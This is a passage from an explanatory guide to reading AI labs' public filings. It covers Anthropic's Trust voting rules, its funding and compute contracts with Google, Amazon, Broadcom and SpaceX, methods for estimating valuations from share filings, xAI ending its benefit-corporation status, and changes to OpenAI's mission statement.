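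| Overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | The founders and employees | Majority of founders; employee threshold in the governing documents | Either group |

It is unclear how independent the employees' vote would be, because the founders manage the company that employs the Class E holders. Management decides whom to hire, and so who receives the stock. Employees lose the stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to Rijo. This keeps rival labs from gaining influence over Anthropic through former staff, but a researcher who left for another lab over a safety disagreement would also lose the vote, and that researcher might know the most about the dispute. If joining a competitor is the only trigger, people who left for a university or a nonprofit would keep their vote.

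Employees might protect the Trust if they thought the founders were abandoning the company's mission. But many also own ordinary stock, and they have reason to be loyal to the founders. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman concluded from this that formal power in an AI company may not match real power. If Mowshowitz is right, employees in a similar revolt at Anthropic could join the founders in voting to overrule the trustees instead of threatening to resign.

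Mowshowitz also writes that the founders will "largely run Anthropic indefinitely". This is a fair description of daily management, since Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president and chair of the board. But it overstates their formal control, because the Trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive. If the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, though, trustees planning such a dismissal would have to consider whether they could keep their powers afterwards. The threat of a quick override would strongly deter them, but if an override took months, the board would have time to act first.

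Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock to disappear or change hands, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the filing as quoted by KSL. If someone who did not share the company's mission obtained the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. These provisions offer much weaker protection than the Trust, because the new holder could choose most of the directors who interpret them, and Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in that interpretation.

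### Which earlier doubts the filing settled

In 2024, Stein-Perlman feared that a few large investors could strip the Trust of its powers once it did something they disliked. Under the listing terms, they can't do this through any decision that requires a majority of the general vote, because outside investors can't reach 50% without the founders. Under the older charter reported by AI Lab Watch, one way to change the Trust's rights required 85% of the general vote. If that rule still applied, the founders' 50.1% would be far more than they needed to block such a change.

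Since the listing, the danger he described comes from the founders rather than investors. Under the old charter, one of the two routes already required the consent of most of the founders' stock. The founders now hold a fixed majority of the general vote, which selling their shares will not reduce. Whether this makes the Trust more or less secure depends on whether a future conflict is with the investors or with management.

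The filing also largely answered loops's question about whether unpublished rules gave Anthropic a role in choosing trustees. Trustees elect their successors, and the company gets advance notice. loops had also suspected that a private Voting Agreement might limit the Trust's choice of directors. The extra approval required for one of the four seats is at least one such limit, whether or not it comes from that agreement.

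Two of the three private contracts behind the earlier charters are now on the SEC's website. Rijo's inventory includes the Trust Agreement and an investors' rights agreement. It also lists a stockholders' agreement among the material contracts, but does not mention a document called the Voting Agreement. Investors in private companies often agree that their voting agreement will end when the company lists. To find out whether the Voting Agreement still binds the Trust, a reader can check the stockholders' agreement for a termination clause, or the final prospectus for a statement that the Voting Agreement ended at the listing.

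## Finding what investors and suppliers were promised

Amazon's and Google's Class N shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, but both companies have contracts that govern how much more funding Anthropic can draw and how much computing capacity it must buy. Anthropic published these contracts, with parts blacked out, alongside its prospectus in October 2026. Labs that have not filed a prospectus usually keep such contracts private.

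### The usual rights of preferred stockholders

Suppose an investor buys 2 million preferred shares in a startup at $10 each, while the founders and employees hold 8 million common shares. The investor has paid $20 million for 20% of the company.

A liquidation preference lets the investor take back its $20 million before common stockholders receive anything from a sale or winding-up. If the company sells for $50 million, the investor's 20% share would be worth only $10 million, so it takes the preference and the other stockholders split the remaining $30 million. If the company sells for $300 million, the investor does better by using its conversion right to exchange its preferred shares for common ones and collect 20%, or $60 million. The two choices are worth the same at $100 million. Some preferred stock is "participating", so the holder takes both the preference and a share of the remainder,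 which would total $76 million in the $300 million sale.

Anti-dilution provisions work by reducing the conversion price, which determines how many common shares each preferred share turns into, if the company later sells shares more cheaply. The most common formula is a weighted average:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (shares before the sale + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) / (shares before the sale + new shares sold)

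If the startup sells 2 million new shares at $5, it raises $10 million, enough to buy 1 million shares at the old price. The conversion price falls to $10 × 11/12, or about $9.17, and the investor's 2 million preferred shares now convert into about 2.18 million common shares. A harsher version, the full ratchet, cuts the conversion price to $5 and gives the investor 4 million common shares.

Preferred stockholders can often veto a few large decisions, such as selling the company or creating a class of stock that ranks above theirs. Bigger investors also get information rights, which typically cover regular financial statements and the yearly budget. A lab's main investors may therefore know its results years before the public does.

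Rights that belong to a whole class of stock have to be in the charter, but a promise to one investor can stay in a private contract.

| Right | Where it usually is | Public before a listing? |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidation preference, conversion, anti-dilution | Charter | Yes |
| Vetoes | Charter, investors' rights agreement, or both | In part |
| Information rights, the right to buy into later rounds | Investors' rights agreement | No |
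| Promises about whom to elect as directors | Voting agreement | No |
| Conditions on future funding, terms of convertible notes | Purchase agreement with the investor | No |

Preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company goes public, which ends the preferences and most of the vetoes. Funding and supply contracts can last much longer.

### Google's and Amazon's conditional funding

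The October S-1 is on EDGAR under accession number 0001628280-26-067168, and its index page links to each exhibit. Rijo's inventory lists Exhibit 4.1 as a sample share certificate, Exhibit 4.2 as the investors' rights agreement, and Exhibits 4.3 to 4.7 as contracts under which Google, Amazon's cloud business or Broadcom finances Anthropic. The prospectus summarizes the main agreements, so it is easiest to start there and use the exhibits to look up definitions.

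Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's nonvoting preferred stock under an agreement signed in March 2026 (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Anthropic disclosed that it had historically exceeded the targets and had drawn none of the money by June 30. The $30 billion that Rijo said Google could tie to revenue targets includes the $10 billion Google had already paid.

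The amount left shrank again at the listing, when Google bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale, leaving $10 billion of the $20 billion available. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the private sale and the public offering had closed. In the same private sale, the chipmaker AMD paid $2.5 billion toward an earlier promise of up to $5 billion. So $12.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale, as Zinner pointed out, was money that Anthropic had already disclosed as future financing. Adding the whole sale to those earlier commitments would count that $12.5 billion twice.

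Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of preferred stock in April and promised up to $15 billion more, available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Now that Anthropic has listed, Amazon receives shares for each amount drawn, up to a cap of 12% on its stake, and interest-free notes for anything above the cap. Google's cap is 14.99%.

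Amazon nevertheless owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing. Each investor can waive its own cap, so Amazon may have done so, or the agreement may count shares differently from the prospectus. A reader could check how Amazon's exhibit defines the cap. Because an investor can waive the cap on its own, it gives Anthropic little protection against a large stockholder. The cap more likely exists for the investor's benefit, perhaps to avoid accounting or competition rules that apply to bigger stakes.

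Amazon also had a right of set-off on $6.2 billion of older notes that the cap had kept from converting into shares. If Amazon owed Anthropic $1 billion under certain commercial agreements when a $1 billion note came due, it could cancel one debt against the other. This would matter most if Anthropic were insolvent, because Amazon could recover the full amount while other unsecured lenders waited for a share of what was left.

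The suppliers' most valuable rights are probably in the purchase contracts. In the October prospectus, Anthropic committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon through April 2036, and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033, "regardless of actual usage". Rijo (2026) added these up to $269.4 billion in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. Anthropic can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. A supplier with no votes therefore has a firmer claim on Anthropic's future income than any Class A stockholder, though Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used its contract to pressure the company.

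Searching the whole prospectus for each supplier's name is a more reliable way to find such deals than reading only the sections on principal stockholders and related parties, which mostly omit Anthropic's suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing companies' filings, explained that these sections cover holders of voting stock, while the suppliers hold Class N stock.

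### Broadcom's notes and how their interest grows

Broadcom designs chips with Google and leases equipment to Anthropic. In Exhibit 4.4, a note purchase agreement effective March 31, 2026, Broadcom committed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as payment for the quarterly fees on that equipment. Anthropic cannot draw any of this amount in cash. It can issue a note when a fee falls due and pay later, so the arrangement works more like deferred rent than an ordinary loan.

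The notes carry 9% interest a year. Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to the principal, the amount it owes, instead of paying it in cash, so the next quarter's interest is calculated on a larger sum. The quarterly rate is a quarter of 9%, or 2.25%, so a $1 billion note grows as follows.

| Quarter | Owed at the start ($ million) | Interest added ($ million) | Owed at the end ($ million) |
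|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 22.5 | 1,022.5 |
| 2 | 1,022.5 | 23.0 | 1,045.5 |
| 3 | 1,045.5 | 23.5 | 1,069.0 |
| 4 | 1,069.0 | 24.1 | 1,093.1 |

The true yearly cost is therefore about 9.3%. After n quarters the debt is $1 billion × 1.0225ⁿ, or $1.56 billion after five years, compared with $1.45 billion without compounding. Notes issued during what the agreement calls a Breach Period carry a 13% rate, which would bring the debt to $1.90 billion after five years.

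Anthropic can issue notes only as fees fall due, so it would not owe interest on the full $42 billion from the first day. If it issued $2.1 billion of notes every quarter for five years, it would owe about $52.3 billion when it issued the last one, including $10.3 billion of interest. The real schedule will differ, and Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before the listing. The notes can also convert into shares, in which case Broadcom would get stock instead of some or all of the rent.

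*Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article from October 1 carried by KSL, put the notes at about a third of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease commitment. According to the article, the agreement's main weakness as a safety net is that missing certain payments could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due at once and also reduce its access to the notes. Anthropic acknowledged "potential conflicts of interest" in relying on one company for both hardware and financing.

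Broadcom also has a lot at stake. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom is supporting the chips' residual value (their later worth) for an amount equal to the senior part of the debt. In April, Broadcom had told its investors that use of the capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", according to a filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*.

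### Why Anthropic reported an $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly from one accounting charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, called the loss one of the largest any company has ever recorded in a half-year.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
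|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Increase in the value of convertible notes | −72.4 |
| All other costs and income (calculated from the other lines) | −24.6 |
| Net loss | −80.7 |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price set in advance. If those shares become worth more than the loan, the note is worth as much as the shares. Anthropic records its notes at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for. When that value rises, Anthropic owes the holder something more valuable, so it has to count the increase as a cost even though it pays no cash.

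By September 30, 2026, Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share, which implies that they could convert into about 1.84 billion shares. Their principal was only $6.2 billion, so Amazon had paid an average of roughly $3.37 for each of those shares. Each $1 rise in the share price added about $1.84 billion to both Anthropic's liabilities and its reported loss. In its amended prospectus of November 10, Anthropic reported a $94.3 billion charge for the first nine months of the year, from increases in the notes' value "resulting from increases in our enterprise valuation". About $21.9 billion of that came in the third quarter.

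The same revaluation produces a profit for Amazon. It booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter, Fortune (2026) reported, though part of that came from its preferred stock. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion on September 30, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. Some difference is normal because a borrower's estimate reflects its own credit risk, but neither company has explained one this large.

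Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, according to Mowshowitz. That figure must exclude money from investors, because Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May. Mowshowitz concluded that the company is profitable and that the loss was just "the stock going up". The revaluation does explain most of the loss, but Anthropic would still have lost $8.3 billion without it. Positive cash flow alone does not make a company profitable in the accounting sense, because a company can report a loss and still take in more cash than it spends if it pays staff partly in stock or if customers pay in advance.

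The charge should shrink or disappear from 2027, because Amazon's notes converted into shares when Anthropic went public. The 2026 annual report will probably include one more charge. If all the notes converted at the offer price of $83, they were worth about $153 billion at conversion, which would add around $22 billion to the fourth-quarter loss.

### Contracts in other companies' filings

SpaceX filed publicly for its own listing on May 20, 2026, five months before Anthropic did. According to its prospectus, Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX "$1.25 billion per month through May 2029" for computing, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) posted the passage the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) multiplied the monthly fee by the three-year term, which gives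 the most Anthropic could have to pay.

On June 1, SpaceX added to its prospectus that the notice could be given only after an initial three months, as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported. Three months plus 90 days is about half a year, so Anthropic had firmly committed to at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* observed that SpaceX had left out the reduced fee, so the exact minimum could not be calculated.

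By October the arrangement had grown into agreements for up to $120.5 billion of capacity, at about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that the agreements could end as early as the start of April and the end of May, before much of the replacement capacity arrives. The short commitment protects Anthropic from overpaying, but SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose the computers.

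A reader can find disclosures like this by searching EDGAR's full text for a lab's name and looking at filings by its suppliers, investors and landlords, but this will miss many of them. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted eighteen relationships. Both sides named each other in four, only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. Alphabet's filings refer to a $20 billion commitment to "a private company", and SpaceX's quarterly report calls Anthropic "Customer B", so searching for known amounts and dates also helps.

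Companies must disclose what is material, meaning important to their own investors, and a contract can be material to one party but not the other. Anthropic's $11.6 billion agreement with Akamai, which runs cloud and content delivery networks, is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year. Akamai reported the agreement to the SEC, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google, which had risen to about $121.3 billion in the November prospectus, comes to only 4% of Alphabet's revenue a year, and Alphabet doesn't name the customer. Small suppliers' filings are therefore often the better place to look. Amazon is an exception, because it recorded $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes in a quarterly report before Anthropic had published any accounts, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

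### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements. Three asterisks in square brackets mark each gap, next to a reference to Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what a filing must contain. The item lets a company omit information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material. The company decides what qualifies without asking permission first, but the SEC's staff can demand the full text and object to the omissions.

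According to Rijo, the missing details include the price of each pod of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several conversion prices. Readers can therefore see how each mechanism works but not the level at which it takes effect. For example, they know that Google may defer money if Anthropic misses a revenue target, but not whether that target is 10% or 60% below Anthropic's current revenue.

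Up to $20 billion depended on the number, so it may seem odd to call it immaterial. Anthropic could argue that it had always beaten the targets and never drawn the money. That argument would be weaker if its growth slowed, which is when investors would most want to know the number.

Arithmetic can fill some gaps. For example, the average conversion price of $3.37 for Amazon's notes comes from figures that both companies published, not from the contract. The SEC's correspondence with a company about its filing is another source. SEC staff post these letters on EDGAR no sooner than 20 business days after finishing a review. If the staff objected to a redaction, the objection should appear in the letters, and Anthropic may have refiled the exhibit with less text redacted.

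## Estimating a lab's valuation from its share filings

Anthropic redacted many prices in its supply contracts, but the price of its preferred stock is harder to hide. A Delaware charter normally states the original issue price of each class, because the liquidation preference depends on it. A company must file the amended charter before it issues a new class, so the price of a funding round can become public before the company announces it.

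### The calculation

The estimate takes one multiplication:

valuation = original issue price of the newest preferred class × fully diluted shares

Fully diluted shares are the issued shares plus those that would exist if holders exercised every option and converted every convertible security. The charter gives the price and the number of authorized shares, which is the most the company may issue, but not the fully diluted count.

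Multiplying a company's authorized common stock by the price of its newest preferred stock usually gives an upper bound on its valuation. Preferred stock converts into common, so the company needs enough authorized common to cover all of its preferred stock and its employees' options. If a charter authorizes 100 million common and 30 million preferred shares, and the newest preferred class costs $12 a share, the upper bound is $1.2 billion. Using 130 million shares would count the preferred stock twice. If the company has issued 45 million common and 28 million preferred shares and promised employees another 12 million, the actual count is 85 million and the valuation is $1.02 billion. Adding together two classes of common stock, like those in Anthropic's charter, can cause the same double counting, because the company may authorize enough Class A stock to replace every Class N share.

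A better estimate starts from the last announced round. Dividing that round's valuation by its share price gives the fully diluted share count at the time, and the new charter shows how many shares the company is adding. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge Global's marketplace for private companies' shares, lists enough past prices, share counts and valuations to test this method. The table adds only the shares that Anthropic sold at each round's full price.

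| Round | Count from previous round (millions) | New shares (millions) | Price | Estimate | Announced valuation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | 1,096 | 89 | $140.97 | $167 billion | $183 billion | −9% |
| Series G, February 2026 | 1,298 | 113 | $259.14 | $366 billion | $380 billion | −4% |
| Series H, May 2026 | 1,466 | 101 | $589.01 | $923 billion | $965 billion | −4% |

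All three estimates are too low, probably because Anthropic kept giving employees stock between rounds. An older share count gives a much worse result. The March 2024 round implies 613 million shares, and multiplying those by the May 2026 price gives $361 billion.

### What can spoil the estimate

One funding round can have several share prices. Series H had four parts, two at $589.01 and the others at $50.48 and $20.93. The highest price is normally the one that new investors paid. Using $20.93 would value Anthropic at only $34 billion.

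The two cheaper parts also show the problem of unissued shares. Their average price was $33.71, or $3.37 after a later stock split, which matches the average price at which Amazon's notes could convert, so Anthropic had probably set these shares aside for the notes. Amazon still held the notes at the end of September, so the shares would have been authorized but not yet issued, although Forge Global lists them as outstanding. Forge also counts $5.5 billion for these shares as money raised in May. Its four amounts add up to the $65 billion that Anthropic announced, so either Anthropic or Forge may have included money that Amazon had paid in earlier years.

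Employee stock is often the largest unknown. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites Anthropic's final prospectus for 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to employees who stay long enough. Together they make up about 16% of the fully diluted stock, and neither has to appear in a charter. Some of these shares will never be issued because employees will leave before earning them.

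The fully diluted count also treats an option as a whole share, although its holder has to pay the exercise price to get one. This hardly changes the result at Anthropic, where the average exercise price is $2.91 and employees would pay about $5.2 billion in total, or 0.3% of the company's value. The error is larger at a startup whose share price has barely risen since it granted the options.

A preferred share's conversion ratio can change while its original issue price stays the same, for example when a sale of cheaper shares triggers anti-dilution provisions. If each preferred share converts into 1.2 common shares, it counts as 1.2 shares, and the price per common share is the original issue price divided by 1.2.

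The method also values every share at the price of the newest preferred stock, though common stock in a private company is usually worth less. Executives of listed companies report trades in their company's stock on SEC Form 4. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026), filed by Anthropic's chief financial officer, lists options with an exercise price of $1.299, or $12.99 before the split. They expire in May 2034, and such options typically last ten years, so Anthropic probably granted them in May 2024. American companies normally set the exercise price at the appraised value of common stock. Investors had paid $30 for a preferred share two months earlier, so the exercise price implies that common stock was worth about 43% as much as preferred.

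If half of a company's fully diluted stock were common stock at that discount, the company would be worth 28% less than its headline valuation. Part of the discount exists because shares in a private company are hard to sell, not because preferred stock carries extra rights. The gap disappears when the company lists if the preferred stock converts into common.

### The British return of allotments

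British companies report new shares on form SH01, the return of allotments, within a month of issuing them. The form gives the number of new shares in each class and the amount paid for each share. Its statement of capital gives the total number of shares in each class after the issue. If a startup issues shares at £50 and its statement of capital lists 2 million shares, multiplying £50 by 2 million gives an estimated valuation of £100 million.

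The form also gives each share's nominal (face) value, which is often a fraction of a penny and unrelated to what investors think the company is worth. The right figure is the amount paid, including any premium above the nominal value. A single round may produce several forms if investors pay at different times, so the latest statement of capital is the best one to use.

The British estimate tends to be too low because a statement of capital counts only issued shares, while the American one tends to be too high because it uses authorized shares. If the startup above had also granted 300,000 options, its fully diluted valuation would be £115 million.

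The calculation is meaningless for DeepMind. Its October 2019 share issue would imply a valuation of about £525 million, but the buyer already owned the whole company and could have picked any price without gaining or losing anything. The method works only when the shares are bought by an outside investor who would lose money by paying too much, and a wholly owned subsidiary of an American lab has no outside investors.

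### From $589.01 to $83

Anthropic's May 2026 round valued the company at $965 billion, or $589.01 a share, which implies 1.64 billion fully diluted shares. In November, the company priced its public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). At that price it was worth about $1.49 trillion fully diluted, according to a Financial Times figure cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). That implies 17.95 billion shares, almost eleven times as many as in May.

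Most of the increase came from a stock split. Anthropic split its Class A and Class N stock ten for one on September 17, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a newswire item on a Chinese financial site. Every share became ten, each worth a tenth as much. Adjusted for the split, the May round had 16.38 billion shares at $58.90 each.

The split applied to both authorized and issued shares, so both figures in a charter from before September 17 are one-tenth of their post-split values. The item refers only to the two classes of common stock. If Anthropic left its preferred stock unsplit, each preferred share would have converted into ten common shares, and the charter could have kept $589.01 as the original issue price.

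The split does not account for 1.57 billion of the shares. When it priced the offering, Anthropic was selling 956 million new Class A shares to the public and 313 million new Class N shares to seven suppliers and business partners, a total of 1.27 billion. The other 300 million or so were probably mostly stock awards to employees since May, though rounding and differences in counting may account for some. The founders also sold 23.6 million existing shares in the offering, which does not change the count. The underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, then bought another 147 million new shares, which raised the share count to about 18.1 billion and the valuation to just over $1.5 trillion.

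The table shows how far off a reader would be after missing one of these changes.

| Calculation | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $83 × 1.64 billion | Uses the share count from before the split | $136 billion |
| $589.01 × 17.95 billion | Uses the price from before the split | $10.6 trillion |
| $83 × 16.38 billion | Leaves out the new shares | $1.36 trillion |
| $83 × 17.95 billion | None | $1.49 trillion |

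Each Anthropic share gained 41% in six months, and the company's valuation rose by 54% because there were also more shares. Someone who compared only the two prices would wrongly conclude that the stock had fallen by 86%.

### An estimate made before the price was set

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 gave a price range of $70 to $78 but no valuation. Three days later, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) worked one out from the share counts. This was easier than estimating a valuation from a state charter, because a prospectus gives the number of issued shares and employee awards.

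Bot Mutiny found 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, worth between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion. Adding employees' options and stock units brought the count to 15.93 billion and the valuation to between $1.12 trillion and $1.24 trillion. Five days later, the offer price valued the company at $1.49 trillion, so even the highest estimate was 17% too low. At the final price of $83, the same share count would have given $1.32 trillion, so missing shares caused more of the error than the price did.

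According to the site, the count might not include the private sale to suppliers. The count probably also left out the roughly 1.84 billion shares that Amazon was due to receive for its notes. Adding both gives about 18.1 billion shares, or $1.41 trillion at $78 each.

Professional news organizations disagreed just as widely. According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), headlines on the day of the filing valued Anthropic at anything from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, and each figure was consistent with the filing under some way of counting the shares. The lowest equals 13.09 billion shares at $74, the middle of the price range. The highest implies about 18 billion shares at $78 and is close to the figure in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026).

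The choice of share count also affects comparisons between companies. News reports ranked Anthropic's listing second by value, behind SpaceX's $1.77 trillion in June. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) showed that the SpaceX figure is its offer price of $135 multiplied by the 13.08 billion shares outstanding after its offering. Anthropic's $1.49 trillion also includes employees' options and unvested stock. Based on outstanding shares alone, counting the private sale and Amazon's notes, Anthropic was worth about $1.28 trillion. The ranking stays the same, but the gap grows from less than $300 billion to almost $500 billion.

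### Amazon's revaluation as a cross-check

An investor's accounts can confirm that a private company's share price has changed. US accounting rules generally let a company carry private stock at cost and revalue it when the issuer sells similar stock at a new price. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, quoted by AllMind, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion "to reflect observable changes in price related to Anthropic's fundings".

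The timing fits the round of May 28. Amazon filed the report on July 31, almost three months before Anthropic's prospectus became public. If a lab did not announce its rounds, an entry like this could be the first public sign of a higher price. Amazon took its price from the same funding, so the entry is not independent evidence of what Anthropic was worth.

The adjustment also gives a rough idea of Amazon's holding. If Amazon had previously carried all its preferred stock at February's price of $259.14, each share gained $329.87, so it held about 153 million shares before the split. At the new price, those shares were worth $90 billion, or 9% of Anthropic.

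That share count does not fit the later filings. The split would have turned 153 million shares into 1.53 billion. Including the shares from its notes, Amazon would then have owned about 19% of the fully diluted stock, but the final prospectus lists its stake as 14.6% of the outstanding stock. Amazon may have carried some shares at a lower value before the adjustment, and so held fewer shares, but that would explain only part of the gap. The revaluation is good evidence that the share price rose, but a poor guide to the size of Amazon's stake.

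### What a valuation says about cash

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was post-money, meaning it included the $65 billion raised in the round, less than 7% of the total. Large cloud companies had already committed about $15 billion of the new money, according to *What's rarer than a unicorn?* (Roytburg, 2026). The remaining $900 billion of the valuation was an estimate of the existing shares' value, based on the price of the new ones.

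Anthropic's balance sheet showed $131.65 billion in cash and marketable securities on June 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's June Share Price Supports an Implied Value Near $998 Billion* (2026). The company could also borrow up to $15 billion through a credit line. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, so it had used up very little of what investors had given it.

Reports on the November offering give several figures for the amount raised, depending on which shares they count.

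| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The public offering before the underwriters bought extra shares |
| $93.5 billion | The public offering with those extra shares |
| $119.5 billion | The public offering and the private sale |
| About $117 billion | What Anthropic expected to keep |

The last figure excludes fees and the roughly $2 billion that went to selling stockholders. It is the best figure for the cash Anthropic received, though investors had already promised $12.5 billion of it.

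Later trading changes the valuation but not the company's cash. On November 19 the stock opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The next day it closed at $88.91, which put the valuation about $470 billion below its high. A week later, Rao exercised options on 830,000 shares and sold them for about $75 million. Anthropic received only the exercise price, about $1.1 million.

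Cash and contractual commitments are more useful than valuation for judging how long a lab can keep paying its bills. According to Zinner, Anthropic had roughly $900 billion of commitments, of which about $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months after September 30. The November proceeds would cover the amount due in those twelve months but only 13% of the total.

The valuation matters if the lab needs to sell more stock. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise another $100 billion by selling new investors about 6% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have to sell them about 12%.

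## Checking what OpenAI's and xAI's filings show about their legal duties

A lab's charter gives the price of its newest shares and sets out its directors' duties, and an amendment can change either. Investors notice a new price quickly, but the press took fifteen months to report that xAI had given up its legal commitment to benefit the public.

### How xAI ended its benefit status

Musk's company incorporated in Nevada on March 9, 2023 as X.AI Corp., a benefit corporation, which is Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation (PBC). This status became widely known only in late 2023, through Peterson's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. The company's purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. That wording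 is broad enough to apply to companies outside AI.

Nevada's requirements for xAI were stricter on paper than Delaware's. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report on its public impact. Delaware requires only a statement to stockholders every two years, with no outside assessor. But enforcement was just as weak in Nevada, because only a director or a large shareholder could bring a claim, according to *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity*.

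xAI ended the status in May 2024, after about fourteen months, so the yearly duties had barely begun to apply. It did not announce the change. CNBC reported it in August 2025 from records at the Nevada secretary of state's office, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. When xAI made the change, Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He later brought a separate federal suit to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, which failed in May 2026 because a jury found that he had filed it too late, O'Brien reported. xAI's change looked hypocritical to critics, but it has no bearing on whether Musk was right about OpenAI.

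Some publications continued to describe xAI as a PBC after that status ended. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) named xAI among the AI companies that had "opted to incorporate" as PBCs. xAI had done so in 2023, but the description was misleading a year after the status ended. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*, a newsletter article about OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, still listed "GrokAI" as a PBC two months after CNBC's report.

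Anyone could have checked whether X.AI Corp. was a benefit corporation in a few minutes. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) for the company had two entries dated April 14, 2023, the articles of incorporation and an initial list, which names a company's officers and directors. Any later amendment would appear as a separate dated entry. The page gives the entity type as "Domestic Corporation (78)", after the chapter of Nevada law on corporations in general. It has no field for benefit status, so a reader would have to open the articles and every amendment to find out whether a company has it.

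SpaceX owned xAI by June 2026, according to Axios. xAI's board now answers to SpaceX, so hardly anyone outside the group could enforce the benefit clause even if SpaceX restored it. X.AI Corp. may still be a separate subsidiary, or it may have merged into another company. Readers can check the "Entity Status" field in its Nevada record and the list of subsidiaries in SpaceX's SEC filings.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

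OpenAI's public record starts with its *Certificate of Incorporation of a Non-Stock Corporation*, which Delaware received on December 8, 2015. A non-stock corporation has no shareholders. Because OpenAI, Inc. is a tax-exempt charity, it must also file an annual return, Form 990, with the IRS. The return includes a field for a brief description of the organization's mission.

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the answers for 2016 to 2024. The returns are free to read on ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer. Fortune (2026) counted six changes of wording in nine returns. The table lists the most important changes, including two from a summary of Willison's piece.

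| Return for | Change in the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI drops the aims of building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing its plans |
| 2021 | "Help the world build safe AI" becomes "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI" |
| 2022 | OpenAI adds the word "safely", which stays in the 2023 return |
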